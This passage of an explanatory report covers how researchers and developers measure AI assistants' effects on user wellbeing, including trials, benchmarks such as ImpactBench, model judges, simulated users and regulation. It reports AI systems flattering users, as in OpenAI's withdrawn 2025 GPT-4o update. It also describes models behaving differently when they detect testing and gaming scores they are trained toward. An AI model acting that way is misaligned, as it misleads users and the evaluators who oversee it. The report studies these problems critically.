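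Zhao and colleagues found one hint that long-term use matters. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the effect did not vary with how many minutes a day they used it. Years of use may change people's habits in ways that daily minutes don't measure. But early adopters may also differ from later ones in their jobs, ages or friendships, and the researchers could not randomly assign when people started.

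As more people try AI assistants, researchers will find it harder to run trials that introduce one to new users, and will rely more on asking existing users to stop. A short break can reveal habits that people reverse quickly, such as asking an assistant instead of a colleague, but two weeks is probably too short to recover a skill or friendship neglected for years.

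## Can ratings, simulated users or model judges replace asking people?

AI developers often can't wait for a trial with real users, so they rely on faster methods. They count thumbs-up ratings and hours of use, have a second language model score conversations against written criteria (a model judge), or have a model play the user (a simulated user). These methods cost far less than surveying thousands of people about their wellbeing, but none of them measures wellbeing directly.

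### Satisfaction and outcome

A patient with a cold may be pleased to get antibiotics, which have no effect on cold viruses, so medical researchers record satisfaction with care separately from health. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared survey answers with deaths among nearly 52,000 US adults. The death rate was 26% higher among the most satisfied quarter of patients than among the least satisfied, even after adjusting for differences in health. Satisfaction may have played no part in the deaths, because very ill patients may see their doctors more often and appreciate them more. But anyone who used satisfaction to judge how these patients were doing would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

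A thumbs-up for an AI assistant usually records one person's opinion of one reply, soon after they read it. Time spent is even harder to interpret. An assistant that sorts out a tax form in five minutes instead of twenty leaves the user better off, even though they spend less time with it. Longer use was associated with more loneliness in the four-week ChatGPT trial but had almost no relation to wellbeing in Anthropic's survey, so a developer can't assume that an extra hour of use is a good or bad sign.

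### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During one stage of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and the kinds of reply that score highly become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

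The checks before release had a similar weakness. The automated evaluations mostly looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version.

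OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, because people may think less of flattering advice once they have acted on it, but a person can be satisfied for years with a product that keeps them away from their friends. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of users' wellbeing during the episode, so it doesn't establish how much harm they suffered. The episode is still evidence that ratings can miss a behaviour the developer considers harmful.

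### People prefer the advice that flatters them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past in an eight-turn chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

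| What participants rated | Difference with the flattering model |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |

A developer that chose between these two models by ratings or expected use would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones. In two further experiments with invented quarrels, people's judgements did not change significantly when the tone was warmer or cooler, or when they were told that the advice came from a person.

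The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Some participants may also have been right in their own quarrels, in which case they had good reason to feel surer of it. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions immediately after one conversation, so the experiments don't show how the friendships fared later.

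### Ratings before and after people act

Some of the regret comes later, and ratings capture little of it. Anthropic had a model judge examine about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side.

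Severe cases were rare, from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the full paper on the analysis, calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily.

Anthropic then ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Developers can't learn about a false belief from a user's rating if the user still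 holds that belief.

People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and many who regret taking advice never come back to report it. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant drafted, and 300 regret it. If 200 gave the draft a thumbs-up when they read it and only 15 return to give a thumbs-down, 93% of the ratings the developer sees are positive.

### How ImpactBench scores an assistant

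A model judge can look for harmful advice that users enjoy if someone has described the harm beforehand. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 descriptions of assistant behaviour, called metrics, in a five-step test. Of these, 460 describe something an assistant should do, such as encouraging the user to see other people, and 349 describe something it should avoid, such as claiming to understand the user better than their family does.

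1. Researchers collect criteria from 26 benchmarks, some of them existing tests and others new proposals from specialists. A language model drafts the metrics, and the research team reviews them.
2. Another model writes three situations for each metric, each in a version for a teenager and one for an adult. In one situation, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose.
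3. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns. It has a hidden goal of making the assistant fail, and instructions for particular turns, such as mentioning at turn three that enrolment closes soon.
4. A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. In the example, it looks for an invitation to weigh the courses against the learner's own interests. The judge isn't told whether the behaviour counts as good or bad.
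5. A program converts the verdicts into passes and failures. The assistant passes if it showed a good behaviour or avoided a bad one.

Combining 809 metrics, three situations, two ages and ten models gives 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

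ImpactBench scores what the assistant wrote. It does not measure any user's loneliness, skill or satisfaction with life, and because there was no real student, it cannot show that anyone learned less. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues are clear about this, but their public website presents the scores as an "AI Nutrition Label" with school-style grades, including one for "Overall Impact" that readers could easily mistake for an effect on people.

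The scores are also poor estimates of how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use, because the simulated user is trying to provoke a failure. Reviewers on the research team judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The published figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement:

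κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

This result probably rests on only 36 conversations, because four metrics had several outside reviewers, with nine conversations per metric. If so, the judge matched the experts on 30 of the 36, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. The conversations also came from an earlier set of models.

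The experts also disagreed with one another, with pairs giving the same verdict only 44% of the time on a metric about guiding learners step by step. The low scores for learning may therefore partly reflect unclear criteria for judging good teaching from a transcript.

Random mistakes by the judge make the differences between models look smaller. Suppose two assistants truly pass 80% and 60% of the tests, and the judge gets one verdict in six wrong at random. Their measured rates would be 70% and about 57%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 13. If the judge instead favours certain models, it can create a gap where none exists. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, warns that model judges tend to prefer replies from their own model family. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, and it and another GPT-5.6 model had the two highest scores.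 Both may have deserved their scores, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

One group of seven metrics concerns whether assistants take over the user's planning. All ten models failed all seven, so they can't distinguish a better model from a worse one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria and verdicts before attributing the failures to the models.

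Content validity matters as much here as it does for a questionnaire. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations adequately tested the metric, the outside experts judged them adequate in 20 and inadequate in three, and were unsure in ten. Some reviewers asked whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. Agreement between judges cannot settle that question. Interviews with users might show when they find such closeness comforting and when they find it a problem.

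### Other tests of an assistant's behaviour

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, one of the 26 sources for ImpactBench, covers seven areas of a good life. It scores answers to single questions, so it can't detect when an assistant gives sound advice at first but abandons it after the user objects. HumaneBench, also a source, checks whether replies respect principles of humane technology even when the assistant has instructions to disregard them. Its graded scores can separate a mild lapse from a serious one better than ImpactBench's pass-or-fail scores.

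Developers can also apply a judge to real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model judge to score about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. The judge found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality.

| Test | Conversations | What the judge scores |
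|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Simulated, up to six turns | Whether one behaviour occurred |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Single questions | Answers in seven areas of life |
| Anthropic's guidance study | Real, with Claude | Whether Claude pushed back, kept its position, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly |

Real conversations are better evidence of what users encounter than simulated ones, but they make models harder to compare, because each model receives different questions from different people. They also don't record what happens after the user leaves. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts of conversations with Claude can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

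### Giving clinical questionnaires to simulated patients

Some researchers have tried to measure users' states by simulating the users. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to play people with depression, delusions or psychosis. It based each simulated patient on a chart from a collection compiled by clinical psychologists. Therapists use charts like these to connect a patient's beliefs, thoughts and reactions.

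Each simulated patient first answered a questionnaire about its symptoms, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. The patient then talked to popular characters on Character.AI, including a sadistic villain and a domineering chief executive, while another model steered the conversation towards sensitive subjects and new topics. Afterwards, the patient retook the questionnaire with access to the conversation. Qiu and colleagues report that the patients' mental state got worse in more than 34.4% of simulations.

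This is a useful way to find conversations that a psychologist should read, but it has serious problems as a measure of harm. The PHQ-9 asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, including changes in sleep and appetite, but two weeks did not pass between the tests, and a simulated patient doesn't sleep or eat. The second score records GPT-4o's prediction of how such a patient would answer after such a conversation. That prediction may be accurate, but the evidence for the PHQ-9 comes from people and doesn't apply to a model's predictions. For psychosis, the researchers also turned a scale that clinicians normally complete into a self-report, which would need new evidence even with human patients.

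Qiu and colleagues set GPT-4o to give its most likely answer each time, which makes the scores more repeatable. The scores can still be wrong, because a model that overestimates distress will do so every time. They also used only three simulated patients for each condition, and running more conversations with the same patients wouldn't make them more representative. A fair test would compare the characters with a dull but harmless conversation partner to find out how often scores get worse anyway.

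### Can language models answer for people?

Language models can predict survey answers well. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which answered a large social survey as each person. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.

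Other results are less encouraging for studies of wellbeing. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to play members of the US public and rate how warmly they felt towards various social groups. The average ratings were close to those of a real survey, but the simulated people's answers varied less than real people's. Small changes in the instructions changed the answers, and the same instructions gave different results three months later. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check each one.

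Simulated answers that vary too little can distort the results even when their averages are right. If they vary half as much as real answers, an effect measured in standard deviations looks twice as large. The simulation would also contain too few very lonely people, who may be most at risk.

None of these three studies tested whether simulated users change the way real people do over weeks of using an assistant. In most survey experiments, people read something and answer questions minutes later, and a model can read the same text. Four weeks of using a chatbot also include events that appear in no transcript, such as whether someone called a friend in the evening. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment faded while their attachment grew. Researchers could run simulated users through a similar trial before its results are public, then check whether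 their enjoyment and attachment follow the same trends as the real participants'.

### Proxy reports and observed behaviour

The FDA prefers a count of how often a child scratches to a parent's proxy report of the child's itch. That advice concerns patients in medical product trials, so it applies to AI assistants only by analogy.

A model judge can do either, depending on the question.

| Question for the model | Closest medical equivalent |
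|---|---|
| "How lonely is this user, from 0 to 30?" | A proxy report |
| "Did the user mention cancelling plans with a friend?" | An observer's report on the patient |
| "Did the assistant discourage the user from seeing friends?" | A check on what the doctor did |

ImpactBench uses the last kind of question, which avoids guessing about feelings but gives no information about the user. The signs of regret in Anthropic's analysis are closer to an observer's report, because they come from what real people wrote after acting. EmoAgent resembles a proxy report, such as a parent's guess at how much a child itches. But the parent has at least seen the child, while a simulated patient's answers aren't about any particular person.

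The FDA also suggests setting a minimum amount of regular contact between observer and patient, and keeping the same observer throughout a trial where possible. Developers could apply this advice to model judges. A judge that reads one conversation has had very little contact with the user, and replacing the judge halfway through a study changes the observer.

A lonely user may never mention being lonely, but most users of AI assistants can answer questions about their own lives. Researchers therefore have much less reason to rely on an observer than they would with a small child, and even less reason to rely on a simulation.

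### When can a score stand in for an outcome?

Medical researchers sometimes use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as blood pressure, in place of how patients feel, function or survive because they expect it to predict that outcome. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials of different drugs have found that lowering it prevents strokes.

Expectations that haven't been tested in such trials can be disastrously wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. Many prescribed the drugs in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did so. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats were suppressed to continue treatment or take a placebo.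 *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, even though they had suppressed the irregular beats.

The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. A benchmark could fail in the same way. If an assistant earns points for encouraging lonely users to see their friends, its developer might train it to do so in every conversation. Its score would rise, but a recently widowed man who has just moved to a new town might feel brushed off each time and become lonelier.

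A correlation between flattery and poor wellbeing wouldn't be enough to make a sycophancy score a good surrogate for wellbeing. Using a model judge, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those where they didn't. If distressed people push back more, flattery and distress would be correlated even if the flattery did no harm.

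Developers would need evidence that changing the score changes the outcome, preferably from several trials. Suppose five trials each compare two versions of an assistant, and their sycophancy scores differ by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points. If the less sycophantic version improves users' relationships by about 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 SD respectively, a developer could reasonably forecast the next version's effect on relationships from its score. If the effects were 0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.15 and −0.10 SD, the score would be nearly useless for forecasting.

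Such trials are expensive when effects are small, because detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take more than 6,000 people in each group. Researchers can reduce that number by building versions that differ more than ordinary products do, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, but they must not expose people to serious danger.

Existing trials link a model's behavior only to its more immediate effects on users. Cheng and colleagues found that changing how much a model flattered people changed how those people judged their own quarrels. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth affected attachment but had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. A warmth score may therefore help predict attachment, but it is so far a poor basis for predicting loneliness.

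Even a good surrogate can stop working once developers train their models to score well on it. A model might learn to add a sentence that raises its score from a model judge while the rest of its advice stays the same. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings became less useful as a warning once they were also a training reward. Developers could guard against this by keeping some criteria out of training and occasionally repeating the trials with people.

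### Benchmarks as an early warning

Benchmarks can screen AI assistants much as cell and animal tests screen new drugs before people take them. A bad result can stop a drug, but a good one only justifies the next test. Benchmarks don't have to predict average wellbeing to be useful in this way. If a model advises a simulated 14-year-old to keep their conversations secret from their parents, the developer can fix that without waiting for a trial to measure the harm.

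Simulated conversations can also cover situations that researchers couldn't ethically create with volunteers. VERA-MH, another source for ImpactBench, tests how models respond to users at risk of suicide.

Speed is another advantage. ImpactBench tests each model in 4,854 conversations, and a developer could repeat them after every update to see what has got worse. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were uneasy but lacked evidence, which a sycophancy test might have given them. The company has since decided to include such tests in its release process. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring such audits before release.

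Anthropic changed how it trained its next models after its guidance study found a lot of flattery in conversations about relationships. It trained them on invented examples of the situations that had provoked the flattery, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. The company changed many other things at the same time, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

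A good test result is less informative than a bad one because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently with real users. ImpactBench also tests models through programming interfaces rather than as finished products. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made flattery worse, and a test without that memory would miss the effect.

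Developers should therefore take even a doubtful warning seriously. Checking a false alarm may take only a few days of reading transcripts, while the flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in two days. Developers would still have to ask people about their loneliness before claiming that an assistant reduces it.

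## What would a wellbeing test of a new model look like, and who would require it?

A developer planning to replace the model behind its assistant could find out within a couple of months whether the new one leaves people lonelier than the old one. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 people to different versions of a model and kept most of them for four weeks. A release test would use the same method to compare two real products.

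### The design

The table describes one possible trial, for a general-purpose assistant with millions of users.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of adult users who agree to take part |
| Comparison | The current model or its replacement, chosen at random for each person |
| Concept of interest | How often people felt lonely in the past seven days |
| Instrument | A short loneliness scale that researchers have tested in interviews with AI users |
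| Timing | Before people get their version, and again six weeks later |
| Main result | Difference in average loneliness at six weeks, adjusted for starting scores |
| Other results | Mood, confidence in one's own judgement, evenings spent with others |
| Severe harm | Clinicians look for it separately |

Participants know there are two versions but not which one they have. Both versions have the same name and appearance, so hopes and fears about AI should affect both groups about equally. Some people will still notice a change in tone. The researchers can ask everyone at the end to guess their version, and treat the result with more caution if most people guess correctly.

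The FDA advises drug companies to measure something that a treatment could change meaningfully within the planned trial. Loneliness over the past week can change in six weeks, but job skills probably can't change much in that time. To measure skills, the developer would need longer studies, with tests that people take without the assistant.

It's also worth checking beforehand that the two versions feel different to users. Kirk and colleagues tested theirs on 297 people before the main trial and confirmed that people could perceive the intended differences in warmth. Without this check, a finding of no difference might only mean that the two versions were nearly identical.

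The developer should publish its analysis plan before the trial starts. Otherwise, it could measure many outcomes and report only the ones that suited it. With 20 unrelated outcomes, it would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the two models had identical effects. The plan should also analyze everyone as part of the group they started in, including people who stop using the assistant.

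This trial can't show whether having an assistant is better than having none, because every participant has one. To find that out, a developer would need to run an occasional trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues, in which some people give up AI for a while.

### Testing that the new model is no worse

An ordinary significance test works for proving a benefit, but a developer could abuse it to claim that a new model does no harm by running a small trial. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations either way, so the model could make people a good deal lonelier and the company could still truthfully report "no significant difference".

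A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the new model is not worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is better than that margin. Here are three possible results with a margin of 0.10 SD.

| Average loneliness with the new model | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD higher | −0.05 to 0.09 | Passes |
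| 0.06 SD higher | −0.01 to 0.13 | Fails, although the difference isn't significant |
| 0.05 SD higher | 0.01 to 0.09 | Passes, although users are significantly lonelier |

The last result is possible in any test that has a margin. The developer has found a small harm that it had agreed in advance to tolerate, and it should report both facts.

The minimal important difference (MID) can help set the margin, but the two shouldn't be equal. Suppose the MID for loneliness is 0.5 SD, and people's scores before and after the six weeks correlate at 0.7. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 26% of people will become lonelier by at least the MID even if the average stays the same. If the new model raised everyone's loneliness by 0.5 SD, that share would rise to 50%. A margin of 0.5 SD would therefore allow an additional 24% or so of users to become meaningfully lonelier.

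It makes more sense to start from the number of people affected. If the developer and its outside advisers decide that at most two more users in 100 may become meaningfully lonelier, the margin is about 0.05 SD. They can't derive that limit statistically, so they would have to weigh the harm against whatever the new model does better. They would also need an MID for worsening, which researchers have rarely estimated.

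Small losses can also add up. If each of ten successive models makes people 0.04 SD lonelier than the one before, each could pass a test with a margin of 0.05 SD, and the tenth would leave users 0.4 SD lonelier than the original did. The developer can guard against this by comparing every few releases with the same old model.

### How many people would it take?

For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs

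*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. The same formula works for a non-inferiority test if the two models are equally good and *d* is the margin.

Adjusting for starting scores makes the trial much smaller. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, starting scores account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores. Adjusting removes that variation, so the trial needs only 51% as many participants. The last column gives the harm that each margin would allow under the assumptions above.

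| Difference or margin | People per group | After adjusting for starting scores | Extra people per million who become meaningfully lonelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 32 | 241,000 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 43,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 | 21,000 |

A trial with a margin of 0.05 SD would therefore need about 6,400 people to finish, or 8,000 to enroll if one in five drops out. Paying each participant $40 would cost $320,000. The trial would need far more people if the new model really is slightly worse. If it is worse by 0.02 SD, only 0.03 SD of the margin remains, and each group needs about 17,400 people before the adjustment.

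An average over all users can miss an effect on a few of them. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the UK adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Suppose a new model made those 4% lonelier by 0.5 SD and affected nobody else. Average loneliness would rise by 0.02 SD, and a trial of all users would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. A separate trial of daily emotional users would need 63 per group, so developers should recruit these people deliberately.

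### Watching for rare, severe harm

Even this trial would be too small to rule out rare crises. If none of the 3,200 people with the new model had a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,070.

The trial still needs clinicians to follow up on worrying answers, and rules for stopping early that don't leave the decision to the product team. The search for severe cases has to continue after launch.

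The AI Psychological Research Coalition, founded by Zak Stein, is one attempt to collect such cases. It launched in February 2026 as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. According to Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that supports it, the coalition invites adults to describe anonymously how prolonged AI use changed their own or someone else's behaviour, mood or relationships. Its other backers include the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the Center for Humane Technology. Questionnaire developers could use these accounts to decide what to ask about. The accounts can't show how common the harms are, because the coalition asks for people who have noticed a significant change and nobody knows how many users they come from.

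### What could go wrong in practice

A developer may want to ship another update in the third week of the trial. It can keep both versions running for the participants, at some expense, while everyone else gets the update, but the results will then apply to a slightly older model. The FDA has a procedure for medical devices in which a company describes planned changes in advance and explains how it will manage them. An AI developer could similarly announce which changes would require a new trial. New personality training or a longer memory probably would, but a faster way of writing code wouldn't. A standing panel of users who have already consented would save weeks of recruitment.

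At a 2025 FDA meeting on AI for mental health, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency short of resources. This is a strong objection to testing every update, but a weaker one to testing only the one or two releases a year that change how an assistant behaves toward people.

Many participants will also use other assistants. If they have 40% of their AI conversations elsewhere, an effect of 0.10 SD might shrink to 0.06, and the trial would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. In a non-inferiority test this favours the developer, because anything that makes the groups more alike helps a harmful model pass. Random answers and participants who barely use their assigned version have the same effect. The researchers should record how much participants use other products,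 and recruit mainly people who use one assistant for most purposes.

People who stop answering can also bias the result. If 20% of each group is missing, and the missing users of the new model are 0.25 SD lonelier than those who replied, the researchers will underestimate the model's harm by 0.05 SD, which is the entire margin. They can report how different the missing people would have to be to change the verdict. Phoning a random sample of the missing people also helps.

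Privacy is harder. Hanson explains in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that some US states protect software's conclusions about a person's mental state as health data. Asking people directly, with their consent, avoids some of this legal problem, but people can withdraw consent, and those with the most to hide may never give it. A university could hold the answers and give the developer only group averages. The answers shouldn't be fully anonymous, because someone has to be able to reach a participant who reports suicidal thoughts. Only the clinicians need the list that links names to answers.

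### When developers train towards the measure

Once a loneliness score can delay a launch, developers will want to improve it, and the easiest way may not make anyone less lonely. A model trained on survey answers might learn to tell people that they are never alone while it is there, and some would then count it as company when they answered the questionnaire. A developer could also focus on loneliness while neglecting skills, which the test measured less carefully.

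A developer can even produce a misleading score by accident. Suppose it tests 20 equally good candidate versions on 800 people each and releases the one with the best average. After adjustment for starting scores, each average has a random error of about 0.025 SD. The best of the 20 will typically look about 0.047 SD better than it is, which is nearly all of a 0.05 SD margin. A second trial of the winner, with new participants, would remove this bias.

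The best protection is to keep the final questionnaire out of training. An outside group could email it to users on a date kept from the model and the product team, and developers could promise not to use the answers as a reward signal. The trial should also include a measure that is harder to influence through conversation, such as a friend's count of how often they met the user. A determined developer could still buy its own copy of the scale, so outsiders should vary the questions.

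### Shorter questionnaires from a shared bank

An *item bank* lets researchers vary the questions and still compare scores. It is a large collection of questions about one concept, and researchers have estimated in advance how each question relates to the others. The best known banks belong to PROMIS (the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System), which researchers began building in 2004 with money from the US National Institutes of Health. They cover concepts including depression, anxiety, fatigue and social isolation.

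For a question that people can only agree or disagree with, a common model gives the chance of agreement as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the person's loneliness, in standard deviations above the average, *b* is the level of loneliness at which half of people agree, and *a* describes how sharply agreement rises around that level. The question's information, a measure of how much it helps to estimate the person's loneliness, is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).

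Someone of average loneliness (θ = 0) might answer two questions, both with *a* = 2. If "I sometimes feel left out" has *b* = 0, the person is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If "I feel completely cut off from everyone" has *b* = 2, the person will almost certainly disagree, and the information is about 0.07, roughly a fourteenth as much.

In *adaptive testing*, a computer uses this calculation to choose each question based on the answers so far. Someone who disagrees with a moderate statement gets a milder one next, and the test stops when the estimate is precise enough. PROMIS tests often need only four to twelve questions. Using fewer questions matters most when researchers want a precise score for each person. For a trial that compares averages, a fixed set of four or six good questions from the same bank would work nearly as well and be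 simpler to run.

Researchers estimated the banks' values of *a* and *b* from people who mostly had no AI assistant, so the values may not hold for people who have one. Many of the questions are about symptoms, so they reveal little about differences among people who are already well. To fix these problems, somebody would have to interview AI users, add questions and recalculate the values.

No company has much reason to pay to develop an instrument that its competitors could also use. For the same reason, the FDA encourages drug companies to develop instruments together. The Center for Humane Technology says most groups testing AI's psychological effects still start from scratch, with their own concepts and scoring rules. It is assembling a small steering group to map the field. The group may begin by improving researchers' access to data.

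### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the rules closest to a wellbeing test apply to medical devices. On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health, using the hypothetical example of a prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults. The committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

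According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's members advised developers to choose measures that suit the condition and the patients, including patient-reported outcomes, and said the field needs new measures as well as the existing ones. They had doubts about trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list, presumably because people who are waiting may be disappointed and report worse symptoms. They also said it may be important to show that a chatbot acting alone performs as well as one with human involvement, which is a non-inferiority question. For products already on the market, they wanted monitoring to mirror the evidence collected before approval.

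Speakers from outside the FDA disagreed about which products medical device rules should cover. Thomas Hull, of the company that makes the wellbeing app Ash, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk wellness products. Zuckerman replied in effect that these products can't be classed as low-risk, because a user with mild problems may quickly slip into a crisis. Sneha Dave, who leads a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wanted the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices.

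The FDA has not gone that far. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the paper raises the possibility that the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That approach could work for wellbeing only if the monitoring included a comparison group. The FDA had still not authorised any device that uses generative AI, and ordinary commercial chatbots remained outside its remit. It was planning guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

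### What state laws measure

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, requires companies to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law doesn't specify a questionnaire, define what counts as evidence, or state whether a company should ask users or have software analyse their messages.

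From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two platforms each have a million users, 2,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts in a year. If one platform refers 1,800 of them and the other 300, the worse platform reports the smaller number. The law limits reports to the listed information, which doesn't include the number of users.

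An earlier version of the bill would have made more information public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits.

Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no highly accurate, universally validated method for predicting suicide outside clinical settings that would work at this scale. Language models recognise an explicit suicide plan fairly well, but in testing, one chatbot treated a vague remark about thinking of death as a philosophical question and offered no help. A company could comply with the reporting rule with little idea of how many of its users were suicidal.

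Other states have followed California. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 that governors had signed by the end of July. Most require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, plans for crises and some reporting. In Congress, the SAFE BOTs bill would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers, but it had not become law.

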